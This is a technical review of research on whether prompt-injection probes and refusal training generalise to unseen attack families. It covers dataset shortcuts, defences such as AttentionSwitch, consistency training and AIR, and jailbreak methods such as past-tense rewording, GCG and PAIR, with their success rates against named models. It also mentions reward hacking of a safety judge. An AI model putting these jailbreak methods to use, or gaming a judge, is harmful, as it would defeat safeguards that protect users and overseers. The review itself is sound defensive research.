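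Both features look equally important in the full probe. But the weight of the email layout nearly disappears without dataset B in training, so B must have supplied almost all the evidence that emails are malicious. A negative retention would mean that the weight changes sign, so the feature indicates an attack in one probe and a harmless prompt in another.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, and for Llama it rises from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look like good features.

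Low retention can mean either that a feature is an artifact of one dataset or that it detects a real kind of attack found almost entirely in one dataset. Mosscap is responsible for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset, but it is also almost the only source of password-extraction attacks. A feature that correctly recognised these attacks would also lose much of its weight without Mosscap.

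Removing the shortcuts also barely changed the probe's mean AUC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin's explanation is that other features compensate, which is plausible because the datasets are so easy to tell apart that many features must carry information about the source. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. Reliance on the source is still the most likely explanation for much of the gap, but this experiment provides no evidence for it.

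### Seven standard remedies

If the probe relies on the source of a prompt, methods from domain generalization should help. Fomin tried seven remedies, some from that field and some simpler. The last column gives the change, in points, in the leave-one-dataset-out score.

| Remedy | What it does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training (DANN) | Discourages features that reveal the dataset to a second classifier | +0.4 |
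| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-size weighting | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | Does the same more mildly | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Rebalances malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Shortcut removal | Sets the 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B to zero | +0.7 |

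As in DomainBed, no specialised method did much better than ordinary training. This evidence is weaker than DomainBed's because Fomin did not give every method an equal hyperparameter search and describes the tuning as "reasonable but non-exhaustive". Domain-adversarial training was also unstable, improving results on BIPIA by 13 points and lowering them on Mosscap by 9, and Fomin acknowledges that better settings may exist. Class balancing was barely tested, since the original probe already balanced the classes. The changes also appear to be measured in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap the methods were meant to close is in AUC.

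The most informative failure was subspace projection, which removed the directions that identify a prompt's dataset and lowered the score by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the particular directions removed. The effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Some of the information that reveals a prompt's source apparently also helps detect attacks, so removing it makes detection worse. Fomin calls this a partial overlap and says that it doesn't prove a causal connection.

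In their later study, David and Fomin had more success by changing what the probe reads. They appended a short instruction to each prompt asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. Across nine left-out datasets, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking the model to classify the prompt as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, worked almost as well, so the improvement seems to come from asking for a classification at all rather than from mentioning malice.

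On HarmBench, the instruction raised the AUC on Llama from 0.81 to 0.91. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe still missed more than half of the requests. David and Fomin compared several instructions on the left-out datasets, so the best one's gain is probably a little exaggerated.

### Layer choice, pooled scores and what was left out

To compare four language models, Fomin chose each model's layer and token position by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which is oracle selection. Average accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on which of seven combinations of layer and position was used. At one layer, reading the very last token instead of the end of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%.

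Choosing the layer on the left-out datasets raises the left-out scores and makes the gap look smaller, so this bias doesn't undermine the study's main claim that ordinary cross-validation is too optimistic. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin kept the last layer as the default although an earlier one was slightly more accurate, so the reported 0.912 was not the best score in the search. But the other models' scores probably overestimate performance on the next new dataset. It would be stricter to choose the layer by leaving out one of the training datasets at a time, as in DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out selection.

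However, the pooled AUC may exaggerate the gap. Fomin trained 17 probes, one for each left-out dataset, and ranked all their scores together. If one probe generally gives lower scores than another, its malicious prompts can rank below the other's benign prompts, even when each probe ranks its own prompts perfectly. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls such pooling "very risky" for this reason.

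*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) identifies one way this happens. Leaving out examples of one class shifts the balance of the training data towards the other class, which biases the model towards the wrong answer on the examples left out. On random data, where a fair test would give an AUC of 0.5, leaving out one example at a time gave an average AUC of 0.23 with a method similar to Fomin's probe. The effect shrinks when more examples are left out together, but it can persist.

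In Fomin's data, leaving out BIPIA lowers the malicious share of the training set from 47% to about 39%. Fomin's equal weighting of the two classes should correct for most of this shift, though not for every difference between probes. David and Fomin acknowledge such differences in their own study and advise readers to compare changes in AUC rather than rely on absolute values. But pooling can't explain everything, because a single probe scored all the BIPIA prompts and the AUC within that dataset was only 0.655.

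Duplicates have the opposite effect. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them benign. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove the copies from the others, so the probe had already trained on some of the prompts it was tested on.

Leaving out one dataset can also leave attacks of the same family in training. When HarmBench is the test set, for example, the probe still trains on AdvBench. When Fomin left out both, detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out both jailbreak datasets lowered detection only from 70.8% to 69.8%, but this doesn't show that the probe could handle a new family of jailbreaks, because mixed datasets that also contain jailbreaks, such as Qualifire, remained in training.

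### From detectors to refusals

Fomin's test uses fixed datasets, and Fomin states that it does not measure "robustness to adaptive attackers", who would design attacks to evade the detector. The study also does not directly measure refusals, because Fomin did not check whether the language model would have complied with the prompts.

The results still matter for refusal training, which can reward the same shortcut when the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. The probe results show that this shortcut is easy to find in current models' activations and that ordinary test scores don't reveal it.

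But refusal training can change every layer of the model, whereas a probe can only put weights on existing features. All seven remedies had the same restriction, so their failure doesn't show that similar methods would fail if they could change the model. Refusal training might create features that indicate harm more reliably than anything a probe can find in the original activations, but it might also learn the shortcuts more thoroughly.

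A model can also detect harmful requests that a probe on its activations misses. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B, without any further training, to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. It caught 85.8% of the harmful requests, with false alarms on 4.4% of benign prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, the probe caught 67.0%. The probe did better on indirect prompt injection, catching 64.9% of attacks to the model's 7.1%. Classifying a prompt as unsafe is not the same as refusing to answer it, so to find out how well refusals generalize, researchers would have to leave some attacks out of refusal training and then count the model's harmful answers to them.

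## Refusal training tested on attack families left out of training

Several studies have left attacks out of safety training and then counted how often the model still refused them. Their scores are hard to compare because some held out only the harmful requests and others held out the whole attack technique.

### What a test can hold out

The table lists the options from the weakest test to the strongest.

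| What is new in the test | What a good score shows | What else could explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful requests | The model did not just memorise the training requests | It recognises the template |
| The template, from a known family | The refusals don't depend on one template's wording | It recognises the technique |
| The whole family | The refusals carry over to a technique absent from the safety training | The new family resembles one used in training |
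| An attack published after all training ended | The developer can't have trained on that attack | The attack reuses an old technique |

Chang and colleagues combined 300 harmful requests with 91 templates. Two safety-trained copies of the same pretrained model tended to fail on the same pairings of request and template, even after the researchers subtracted the average effect of each request and each template. Even the weakest test can therefore reveal failures, because a model can resist a template in training and still fail when that template contains a different request.

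Results on a few held-out templates may also be a poor guide to the developer's next model. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the template that worked best against one model also worked best against another in 67% of comparisons when the models differed only in the order of the later training examples. The figure fell to 27% when the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The models had only a billion parameters, but the result is a reason to hold out many templates and repeat the test after each pretraining run.

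The strongest design would combine the last two rows of the table by testing on a new attack family that appeared after training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) supplies ten months of time-stamped jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so researchers can train on early months and test on later ones. The dataset is meant for detectors, but the same split would work for refusals. One of its detectors used human labels only for the first month, then kept retraining on its own labels, and did as well as a detector trained on human labels throughout. This is a good result for adaptation, since the detector kept learning from new prompts as they arrived.

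### New requests in a known rewording

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that rewording harmful requests in the past tense, with 20 attempts per request, raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%. They then tried to remove the weakness from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the model on past-tense versions of 50 other harmful requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

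| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Attack success rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

This is adaptation, because the test applied the same rewording as the training data to new requests. The result shows that a developer can fix this weakness after learning of it, with some increase in over-refusal. It doesn't show whether the fix would work against a different rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could have checked this with little extra work, since they had also measured a closely related rewording that worked on 25% of requests to the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. They report no result for it on the fine-tuned models.

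Two other results in the study come closer to testing a model on a new attack family. One concerns R2D2, which its developers had trained against optimised strings, attack text that an automated search produces. The rewording worked on 98% of requests to R2D2, the highest rate among the eight models in the main comparison. But R2D2 also answered 23% of the requests without the rewording, so its safety training may simply have been weak.

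The other result comes from comparing two generations of OpenAI models. Optimised strings made for a different model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. The rewording worked on 47% and 65% respectively, according to the same judge. GPT-4o was thus almost immune to a known attack but no better protected against the rewording than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest, but did not test, that refusals carry over between languages because a model represents the same idea similarly in each, whereas it has to represent different tenses differently.

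Newer models generally resist jailbreaks much better than older ones, but the improvement is uneven. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the strongest attack, an adaptive search, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Fixed templates were the weakest attack on the two models tested against them. A single persuasive prompt, with no search, succeeded in 0.4% of attempts against Fable 5 but 7.6% against its successor, Fable 5.1, so resistance to an attack family can decline from one version to the next.

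Differences between developers can be larger. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) recast harmful requests as multiple-choice questions. In one set of tests, this worked up to 86% of the time on GPT-4o, at most 12% on GPT-5, and more than 75% on Gemini 3 Pro Preview in at least one variant. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that a version of the 2024 rewording still succeeded on 26% of requests to the image generator GPT-Image-2 within two attempts.

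### AttentionSwitch and its unseen attacks

Obidov and colleagues did test on attack families absent from their training data. Their method, AttentionSwitch, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts the strength of some of its attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token affects the current one. If *o* is a head's output, AttentionSwitch replaces it with

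$$\hat{o}=\alpha\,o,\qquad \alpha=\exp\!\left[\log 5\cdot\tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q\cdot w}{\sqrt{d}}+b\right)\right]$$

Here *q̃* is a normalised list of *d* numbers that the head computes from the current token, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor α lies between one fifth and five. Training also determines which 20% of the heads to adjust.

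AttentionSwitch uses the same kind of pooled-average objective as ordinary refusal training. For harmful prompts, the target answers are based on refusals the unmodified model already gives, and for harmless prompts they are the model's own answers. The training therefore only has to make an existing behaviour more frequent.

The main experiment used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless training prompts. The harmful ones included five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people, and five prompts from GCG, an attack that searches for optimised strings. The test covered these three kinds of prompt and six attacks left out of training. Averaged over five open models, AttentionSwitch rejected 96.58% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 71.2% for the unmodified models.

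Obidov and colleagues then repeated the training with only one kind of harmful example at a time. The rejection rate was 96.44% with plain requests alone (no jailbreaks), 97.18% with GCG alone, and 98.32% with human-written jailbreaks alone. The table shows their results by kind of attack, as percentages averaged over the five models.

| Harmful training examples | Human-written jailbreaks rejected | Six optimised-string attacks rejected | PAIR rejected | Over-refusal |
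|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified models) | 57.2 | 74.1 | 48.9 | 8.6 |
| Plain requests only | 94.4 | 96.7 | 93.8 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.9 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 11.1 |
| GCG only | 93.7 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 11.4 |

One reading is that AttentionSwitch generalizes. The best evidence comes from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps revising the request based on the target's answers. PAIR prompts don't look like plain requests, yet training on plain requests alone almost doubled the share of PAIR prompts that the models rejected, and over-refusal rose by less than two points.

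Alternatively, these families may be too close to the training data, or to each other, to test generalization. Five of the six unseen attacks in the main experiment search for optimised strings, as GCG does, and one of them extends GCG. Such a string usually leaves the harmful request in plain words next to it, so a model that already refuses the request only has to ignore the string. Obidov and colleagues' test leaves out ciphers and translation into other languages, which disguise the request itself, although their review of known attacks mentions both.

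The table gives some support to this second reading, since training on jailbreaks helped most against similar attacks. Training on GCG instead of plain requests helped against optimised strings but not against human-written jailbreaks or PAIR. Training on human-written jailbreaks helped most against human-written jailbreaks and PAIR, which both rely on ordinary language.

These differences are only a few points, however, and 15 harmful examples is a small sample. On DeepSeek-7B, AttentionSwitch rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests alone, but only 72.8% after training on a mixture that included some of those jailbreaks. Examples of an attack are unlikely to make a model worse at resisting it, so the result probably depends heavily on which 15 examples the researchers drew. Repeating the main experiment three times with new random seeds gave nearly the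 same average, but Obidov and colleagues don't say whether the seeds also changed the examples.

A second defence trained without jailbreaks has had similar success. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the internal activations that a jailbreak might cause and trains a correction that pushes them back towards refusal. On three models and six well-known attack families, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. The success of two quite different methods without training on jailbreaks makes it more likely that the well-known families are easy to defend against using only plain requests.

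### The missing baseline

Comparing AttentionSwitch with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 plain requests and 15 harmless prompts would help decide between the two readings. The fine-tuning would have to be adjusted so that both models answered harmless requests about equally often. If the fine-tuned model also rejected about 96% of the attacks, the attack families would be so close to plain requests that any competent refusal training covers them. If it rejected far fewer, the protection would be due to AttentionSwitch. Even then, a test on a more distant family, such as ciphers, would be needed to show how far the protection extends.

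Obidov and colleagues compared AttentionSwitch with ordinary fine-tuning only on the mixture of three kinds, where the baseline mostly broke the models and so was easy to beat. With 30 training examples, the fine-tuned models answered only 24.6% of harmless prompts on average. Four of the five fell to about 24% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, which is no better than guessing.

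Gemma-3-27B was the only model that still worked after fine-tuning, so it provides the only usable baseline for AttentionSwitch. The fine-tuned model rejected 98.96% of the attacks, against 99.86% with AttentionSwitch. The main advantage of AttentionSwitch was that it refused fewer harmless requests, 4.4% against 18.4%.

Obidov and colleagues tuned every method on separate prompts from the three training families, so the six unseen attacks did not influence the choice of settings, as test data does in many studies. But the experiment that used only plain requests reused these settings, which were chosen partly for their performance on human-written jailbreaks and GCG. Its result is therefore not completely independent of jailbreak data, although the effect is probably small.

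The fixed test prompts also make the defence look stronger than it would be against an active attacker. In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues let GCG and PAIR attack the defended models directly, again after training on 15 plain requests. The average rejection rate fell from 93.8% to 81.5% for PAIR and from 95.6% to 88.9% for GCG. On DeepSeek-7B, the rate for GCG fell from 92.8% to 71.5%. The unmodified models have identical scores in both tests, so the fixed prompts had apparently been written against them. AttentionSwitch still did much better than no defence, but holding out a family did not measure how much an attacker could gain by adapting to the defence.

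### Consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from the observation that a model which complies with a jailbreak has often refused the same request in plain form. They therefore use the model's own refusal as the training target. For a plain request *c* and the same request inside a jailbreak, *w(c)*, the original model with weights θ₀ first produces an answer *y* to *c*. Fine-tuning then minimises

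$$-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid w(c)\big)$$

so that the model learns to give the same answer when the jailbreak is present. The method has the unwieldy name of bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It is ordinary supervised fine-tuning except that the answers come from the current model, which saves the developer from maintaining a dataset of refusals that goes out of date.

A second version, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's internal activations *h*. It minimises

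$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(w(c))-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(c)\big\|^2$$

where *l* runs over the layers and *t* over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. This is close in spirit to the image methods that try to keep features constant across domains.

Irpan and colleagues built the training data from HarmBench, adding several kinds of jailbreak to each request. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They took the harmful requests for the tests from two other collections, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. They measured over-refusal on harmless questions that sound harmful (XSTest) and on harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (WildJailbreak). The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as percentages.

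| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

The impressive fall from 67.8% to 2.9% doesn't measure performance on unseen attacks alone, because Irpan and colleagues tested on "a mix of seen and unseen jailbreaks" and did not report separate scores for the two. If a tenth of the ClearHarm prompts used unseen jailbreaks and all the successful attacks came from that tenth, the success rate on unseen jailbreaks would be 29%. The true rate may be much lower, but the published average doesn't rule out 29%.

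The researchers chose each method's learning rate by its combined score on HarmBench and on OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal. In DomainBed's terms, this is training-domain validation, because the training data also came from HarmBench. This avoids leakage from the test collections, but it favours settings that work well on the kind of jailbreak used in training, and it may have favoured aggressive settings. Irpan and colleagues mention that some other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains but lost less helpfulness.

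After BCT, the share of harmless, jailbreak-style prompts that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% (last column), which suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse the style. There are only 105 such prompts, but even the upper end of the 95% interval for the lower figure is 81.7%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would correct the over-refusal. The harmless prompts in the AttentionSwitch study are ordinary instructions and XSTest questions, so its low over-refusal rate doesn't show whether AttentionSwitch has the same problem.

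Consistency training also did not clearly beat more ordinary methods. Fine-tuning on an older model's answers protected Gemini less well than BCT but preserved more of its helpfulness on both tests. On Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the same baseline reduced attack success on ClearHarm to 3.9%, while BCT reduced it only to 33.7%. However, the BCT-trained Gemma answered more of the harmless prompts than the baseline did. Neither comparison includes a model fine-tuned only on refusals of plain requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required jailbreaks in the training data.

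A related study, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), shows why separate scores matter. They trained guard models, which judge whether an answer is safe, to give the same verdict on different paraphrases of that answer. They grouped answers by whether the model had originally scored them as unsafe, ambiguous or safe, and measured how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in each group. They then repeated the test with four writing styles absent from training, such as legal language. The table gives the average over the three groups.

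| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases, before and after training (%) | Unseen styles, before and after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.5 → 24.7 | 49.7 → 40.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 27.9 → 9.1 | 35.9 → 38.5 |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalize to unseen styles. For Llama Guard, about half of the improvement carried over. For Granite Guardian, the reversals fell by two thirds on ordinary paraphrases but became slightly more common in unseen styles. An average over both kinds of test would have hidden that difference, and averaging could be hiding a similar one in the jailbreak results for Gemini.

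### Which attacks are worth training on

Irpan and colleagues discarded every jailbreak that failed against the original model, assuming that successful attacks make the best training data. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) question whether the same is true of whole categories of attack. They define *v(S)* as the safety score of a system defended with examples from a set of attacks *S*, and estimate how much each attack contributes to that score.

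The difficulty is that an attack's contribution depends on what else is in the set. Suppose two attacks expose the same weakness, and training on either one, or on both, raises the score by 0.4. Whichever comes second adds nothing. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with this by averaging an attack's added value over every order in which the *n* attacks could join the set:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

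In the example, each attack gets 0.2.

Zhou and colleagues first checked whether an attack's success rate predicts how useful it is as the only attack in the defence. Across ten categories of attack on Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation was only 0.215. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but was the second most useful category for defending it. Optimised strings had the highest success rate, 62%, but ranked seventh in usefulness.

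This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only ten categories, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The scores were also close together, at 0.904 for the most useful category and 0.846 for the seventh. Finally, Zhou and colleagues put examples of attacks and refusals in the model's prompt instead of training the model, and the examples that work best in a prompt may differ from those that work best in fine-tuning.

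They used the same kind of defence on another model, Ministral-3-8B, to look for the best combination of attacks. The score was weighted 80% on resisting jailbreaks and 20% on avoiding over-refusal. Without a defence, the model scored 0.196.

| How the attacks were chosen | Two attacks | Four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
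| Step-by-step search for the best score | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Training on the two most successful attacks gave a slightly worse defence than training on two random ones, though training on the four most successful worked well. Part of the search's lead may be selection bias, as on Colored MNIST, because Zhou and colleagues chose the winning sets by the same score they report. Choosing even two attacks this way takes 19 evaluations.

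Only one experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B, used actual adversarial training. It tested whether a small model could predict the score of an untried combination from the scores of others. Once the small model had been trained on 150 combinations, its predictions explained about 83% of the variation in the remaining scores. That could save a developer many training runs, but Zhou and colleagues don't report which attacks were most valuable in this experiment.

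Their score also doesn't isolate protection against novel attacks. They kept the test prompts separate from the defence examples but don't describe holding out whole categories, so an attack can get a high value just because training on it protects against that same attack. A developer could adapt the method by calculating *v(S)* only on families outside *S*. An attack would then get a high value only if training on it helped against other families, which is what a developer needs when choosing training data for attacks that don't exist yet.

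## A domain generalization penalty applied to safety training

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) added V-REx, a penalty from the domain generalization literature, to safety training. The model did worse on harmful requests than one trained without the penalty. The paper then changed the penalty so that it could act on only some of the prompts, and the share of unfamiliar harmful requests that the model handled safely in every wording rose from 14% to 61%. This is a much larger gain than any specialised method achieved in DomainBed.

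### One request in several wordings

The training data consist of groups of prompts, and each group expresses a single request in different ways. For safety, Wang and colleagues built the groups from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Some prompts in a group demand an answer in a strict format, such as multiple choice, so a simple rule can check it. Others put the request inside a common jailbreak template and let the model answer freely, so another language model has to judge whether the answer is safe. The different wordings serve as domains, as photographs and sketches do in an image benchmark.

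Supervision is less reliable for the free-form answers. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen-2.5-14B, the same open model being trained, judged them by comparing the probabilities of the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" for ten kinds of harm, including fraud and self-harm. A model can learn to get high scores from such a judge without becoming safer, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is much harder when a rule checks for one correct option.

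Wang and colleagues built similar groups from moral dilemmas and school mathematics problems, and trained on all three subjects together for 3,000 steps. Their main baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, here three, and training makes those that scored above the prompt's average more likely. A second baseline, GSPO, is a variant that adjusts whole answers instead of single tokens. Every method trained on the same groups of prompts, so differences in the data can't explain the results.

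### How V-REx can make the better wording worse

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx as a simpler alternative to invariant risk minimization. If $R_c$ is the risk, or average loss, in domain *c*, and there are *m* domains, V-REx minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}R_c+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[R_c\big]$$

The second term penalises a model for doing better in some domains than in others. On Colored MNIST, for example, a model that classifies by colour has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training domains, and one that classifies by shape has 25% in both. The colour model has the lower average risk, 0.15 against 0.25, but its risks have a variance of 0.0025. If λ is above 40, the shape model therefore has the lower V-REx loss. V-REx accepts lower training accuracy on the assumption that uneven accuracy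 is a sign of a shortcut.

In DomainBed's tests, V-REx helped about as little as the other specialised methods. It reached 68.7% accuracy on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST when its settings were tuned on the test domain. When the settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains, it averaged 52.1% over the three domains, against 52.0% for ordinary training, and stayed within a percentage point of ordinary training on three sets of real pictures.

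But accuracy can also be uneven because one domain is easier or has better supervision. Suppose a group has two wordings, a checkable one with risk $R_a$ and a free one with risk $R_o$. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so the objective becomes

$$\frac{R_a+R_o}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{4}\,(R_o-R_a)^2$$

In this invented example, risk is the share of wrong answers and λ is 10.

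| Model | $R_a$ | $R_o$ | Average risk | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Free wording improves | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Checkable wording gets worse | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Improving the answers to the free wording gives the lowest total. But the model in the last row also has a lower total than the starting model, even though it gives more wrong answers to the checkable wording and no fewer to the free wording. If answers to the free wording are hard to improve, perhaps because their judge is unreliable, the optimiser can still lower the total by making answers to the checkable wording worse.

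The derivative shows when this pays. If $R_o$ stays fixed, the total changes with $R_a$ at the rate

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(R_o-R_a)$$

which is negative when λ is greater than 1 divided by the gap. With a gap of 0.4, the threshold is 2.5. At λ = 10, further damage to the checkable wording keeps lowering the total until its risk reaches 0.40. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Above the same threshold, there is almost always some change to the model's weights that lowers the objective while raising the risk of the better wording. The theorem doesn't show that training will make that change, since the penalty also pushes the worse wording to improve.

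Krueger and colleagues had already warned that V-REx can't distinguish a domain the model has learned badly from one that is inherently noisy. It could therefore produce "equally bad predictions everywhere". In their experiments, V-REx did poorly on artificial data with unequal noise.

### Holding the checkable wording fixed

Wang and colleagues' remedy is anchor invariance regularization (AIR). It treats the checkable wording as an anchor and pulls only the free wording towards it:

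$$\frac{R_a+R_o}{2}+\lambda\,\big(R_o-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the optimiser treat the anchor's risk as a constant when it computes how to change the model. Making the anchor worse would still narrow the gap, but the penalty's gradient leaves out that effect, so the penalty trains the model only to change the free answers. This guarantee covers only the penalty, because both wordings use the same network and a change meant for one can still affect the other, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

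The penalty also lowers the score of the free answers when they do better than the anchor, on the theory that the model has probably found a way to exploit the judge. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a crude rule that gave full marks to any free answer containing certain refusal phrases. The model trained with GRPO alone earned almost perfect marks from this rule but did badly when a proper judge scored its answers. The model trained with AIR also earned high marks from the rule, but it remained much safer according to the proper judge. However, the penalty would also hold back a model whose free answers were truly good and which was merely bad at multiple choice.

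Consistency training has a similar one-way design, with the original model's behaviour on the plain request as its fixed target. This helps only if that behaviour is good, and Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could make a model "consistently *unsafe*". AIR depends less on the model's existing behaviour because its anchor keeps learning from rule-checked answers, but it compares only average scores, whereas consistency training compares the answers or activations themselves.

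There is independent evidence that one-way targets can carry over to new problems, depending on what the method holds constant. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of consistency training. The version that matches answers, applied to jailbreaks, also made models less likely to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Applied to prompts that draw the model into the persona of one historical figure, it stopped the model from adopting 43 others. But the three versions that match internal states made a model more prone to signs of distress after a user repeatedly rejected its answers, the opposite of what the training was for.

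### Results on unfamiliar prompts

For the out-of-distribution tests, Wang and colleagues constructed the prompts with different language models and a different procedure. A group counts as correct only if the model answers every wording in it correctly. GPT-4.1 scored the free answers, so a model could not do well merely by exploiting the judge used in training. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution groups that each model answered correctly.

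| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.73 | 14.71 | 40.71 | 23.05 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.82 | 3.68 | 42.48 | 18.33 |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.78 | 47.79 | 61.06 | 56.54 |
| GSPO | 16.67 | 19.12 | 54.87 | 30.22 |
| GSPO with V-REx | 12.75 | 11.76 | 45.13 | 23.21 |
| GSPO with AIR | 63.73 | 49.26 | 51.33 | 54.77 |

Under GRPO, the average score across the three subjects rose from 23.05% to 56.54%. The abstract reports this difference of 33.49 percentage points as a 33.49% improvement, but the relative increase is about 145%. Under GSPO, the average gain was smaller, at 24.6 points, partly because the mathematics score fell. On safety alone, AIR gained 47 points with either form of reinforcement learning.

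The gain looks larger when counted by whole groups than when averaged over single prompts, the more familiar measure. On that average, safety accuracy under GRPO rose from 73.04% to 88.24%. The group score is arguably the better measure for safety, since an attacker needs only one wording that works. Even the better AIR model failed on at least one wording in more than a third of the groups.

Several commercial models also had low group scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 85.05% of the single safety prompts correctly but only 26.47% of the groups. However, GPT-5.2 had not been trained on these formats, while the AIR models had trained for thousands of steps on similar prompts, so its score is not a fair standard for judging them.

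To see whether AIR changes how the model represents a request, Wang and colleagues also measured how far the last-token activations for each wording lay from the average for its group. AIR reduced the mean distance from 86.47 to 71.54. This is consistent with the model having learned to recognise the common intent, but the distance would also shrink if all prompts had moved closer together, whatever they asked for. They report no distances between groups that could rule this out.

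### Whether unequal supervision made V-REx fail

V-REx appears to do more damage on prompts that resemble the training data. On those prompts, it lowered the safety group score under GRPO from 71.15% to 35.40% and the moral reasoning score from 34.31% to 7.15%. In mathematics, where rules can check most answers, the score fell only from 64.60% to 60.71%. Wang and colleagues say this pattern supports their explanation that V-REx fails when supervision is more reliable for some wordings than for others.

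Separate scores for the checkable and free wordings would test the explanation directly, because V-REx should have made the checkable answers worse. Wang and colleagues report only combined scores, which a general loss of learning from too strong a penalty could also have produced.

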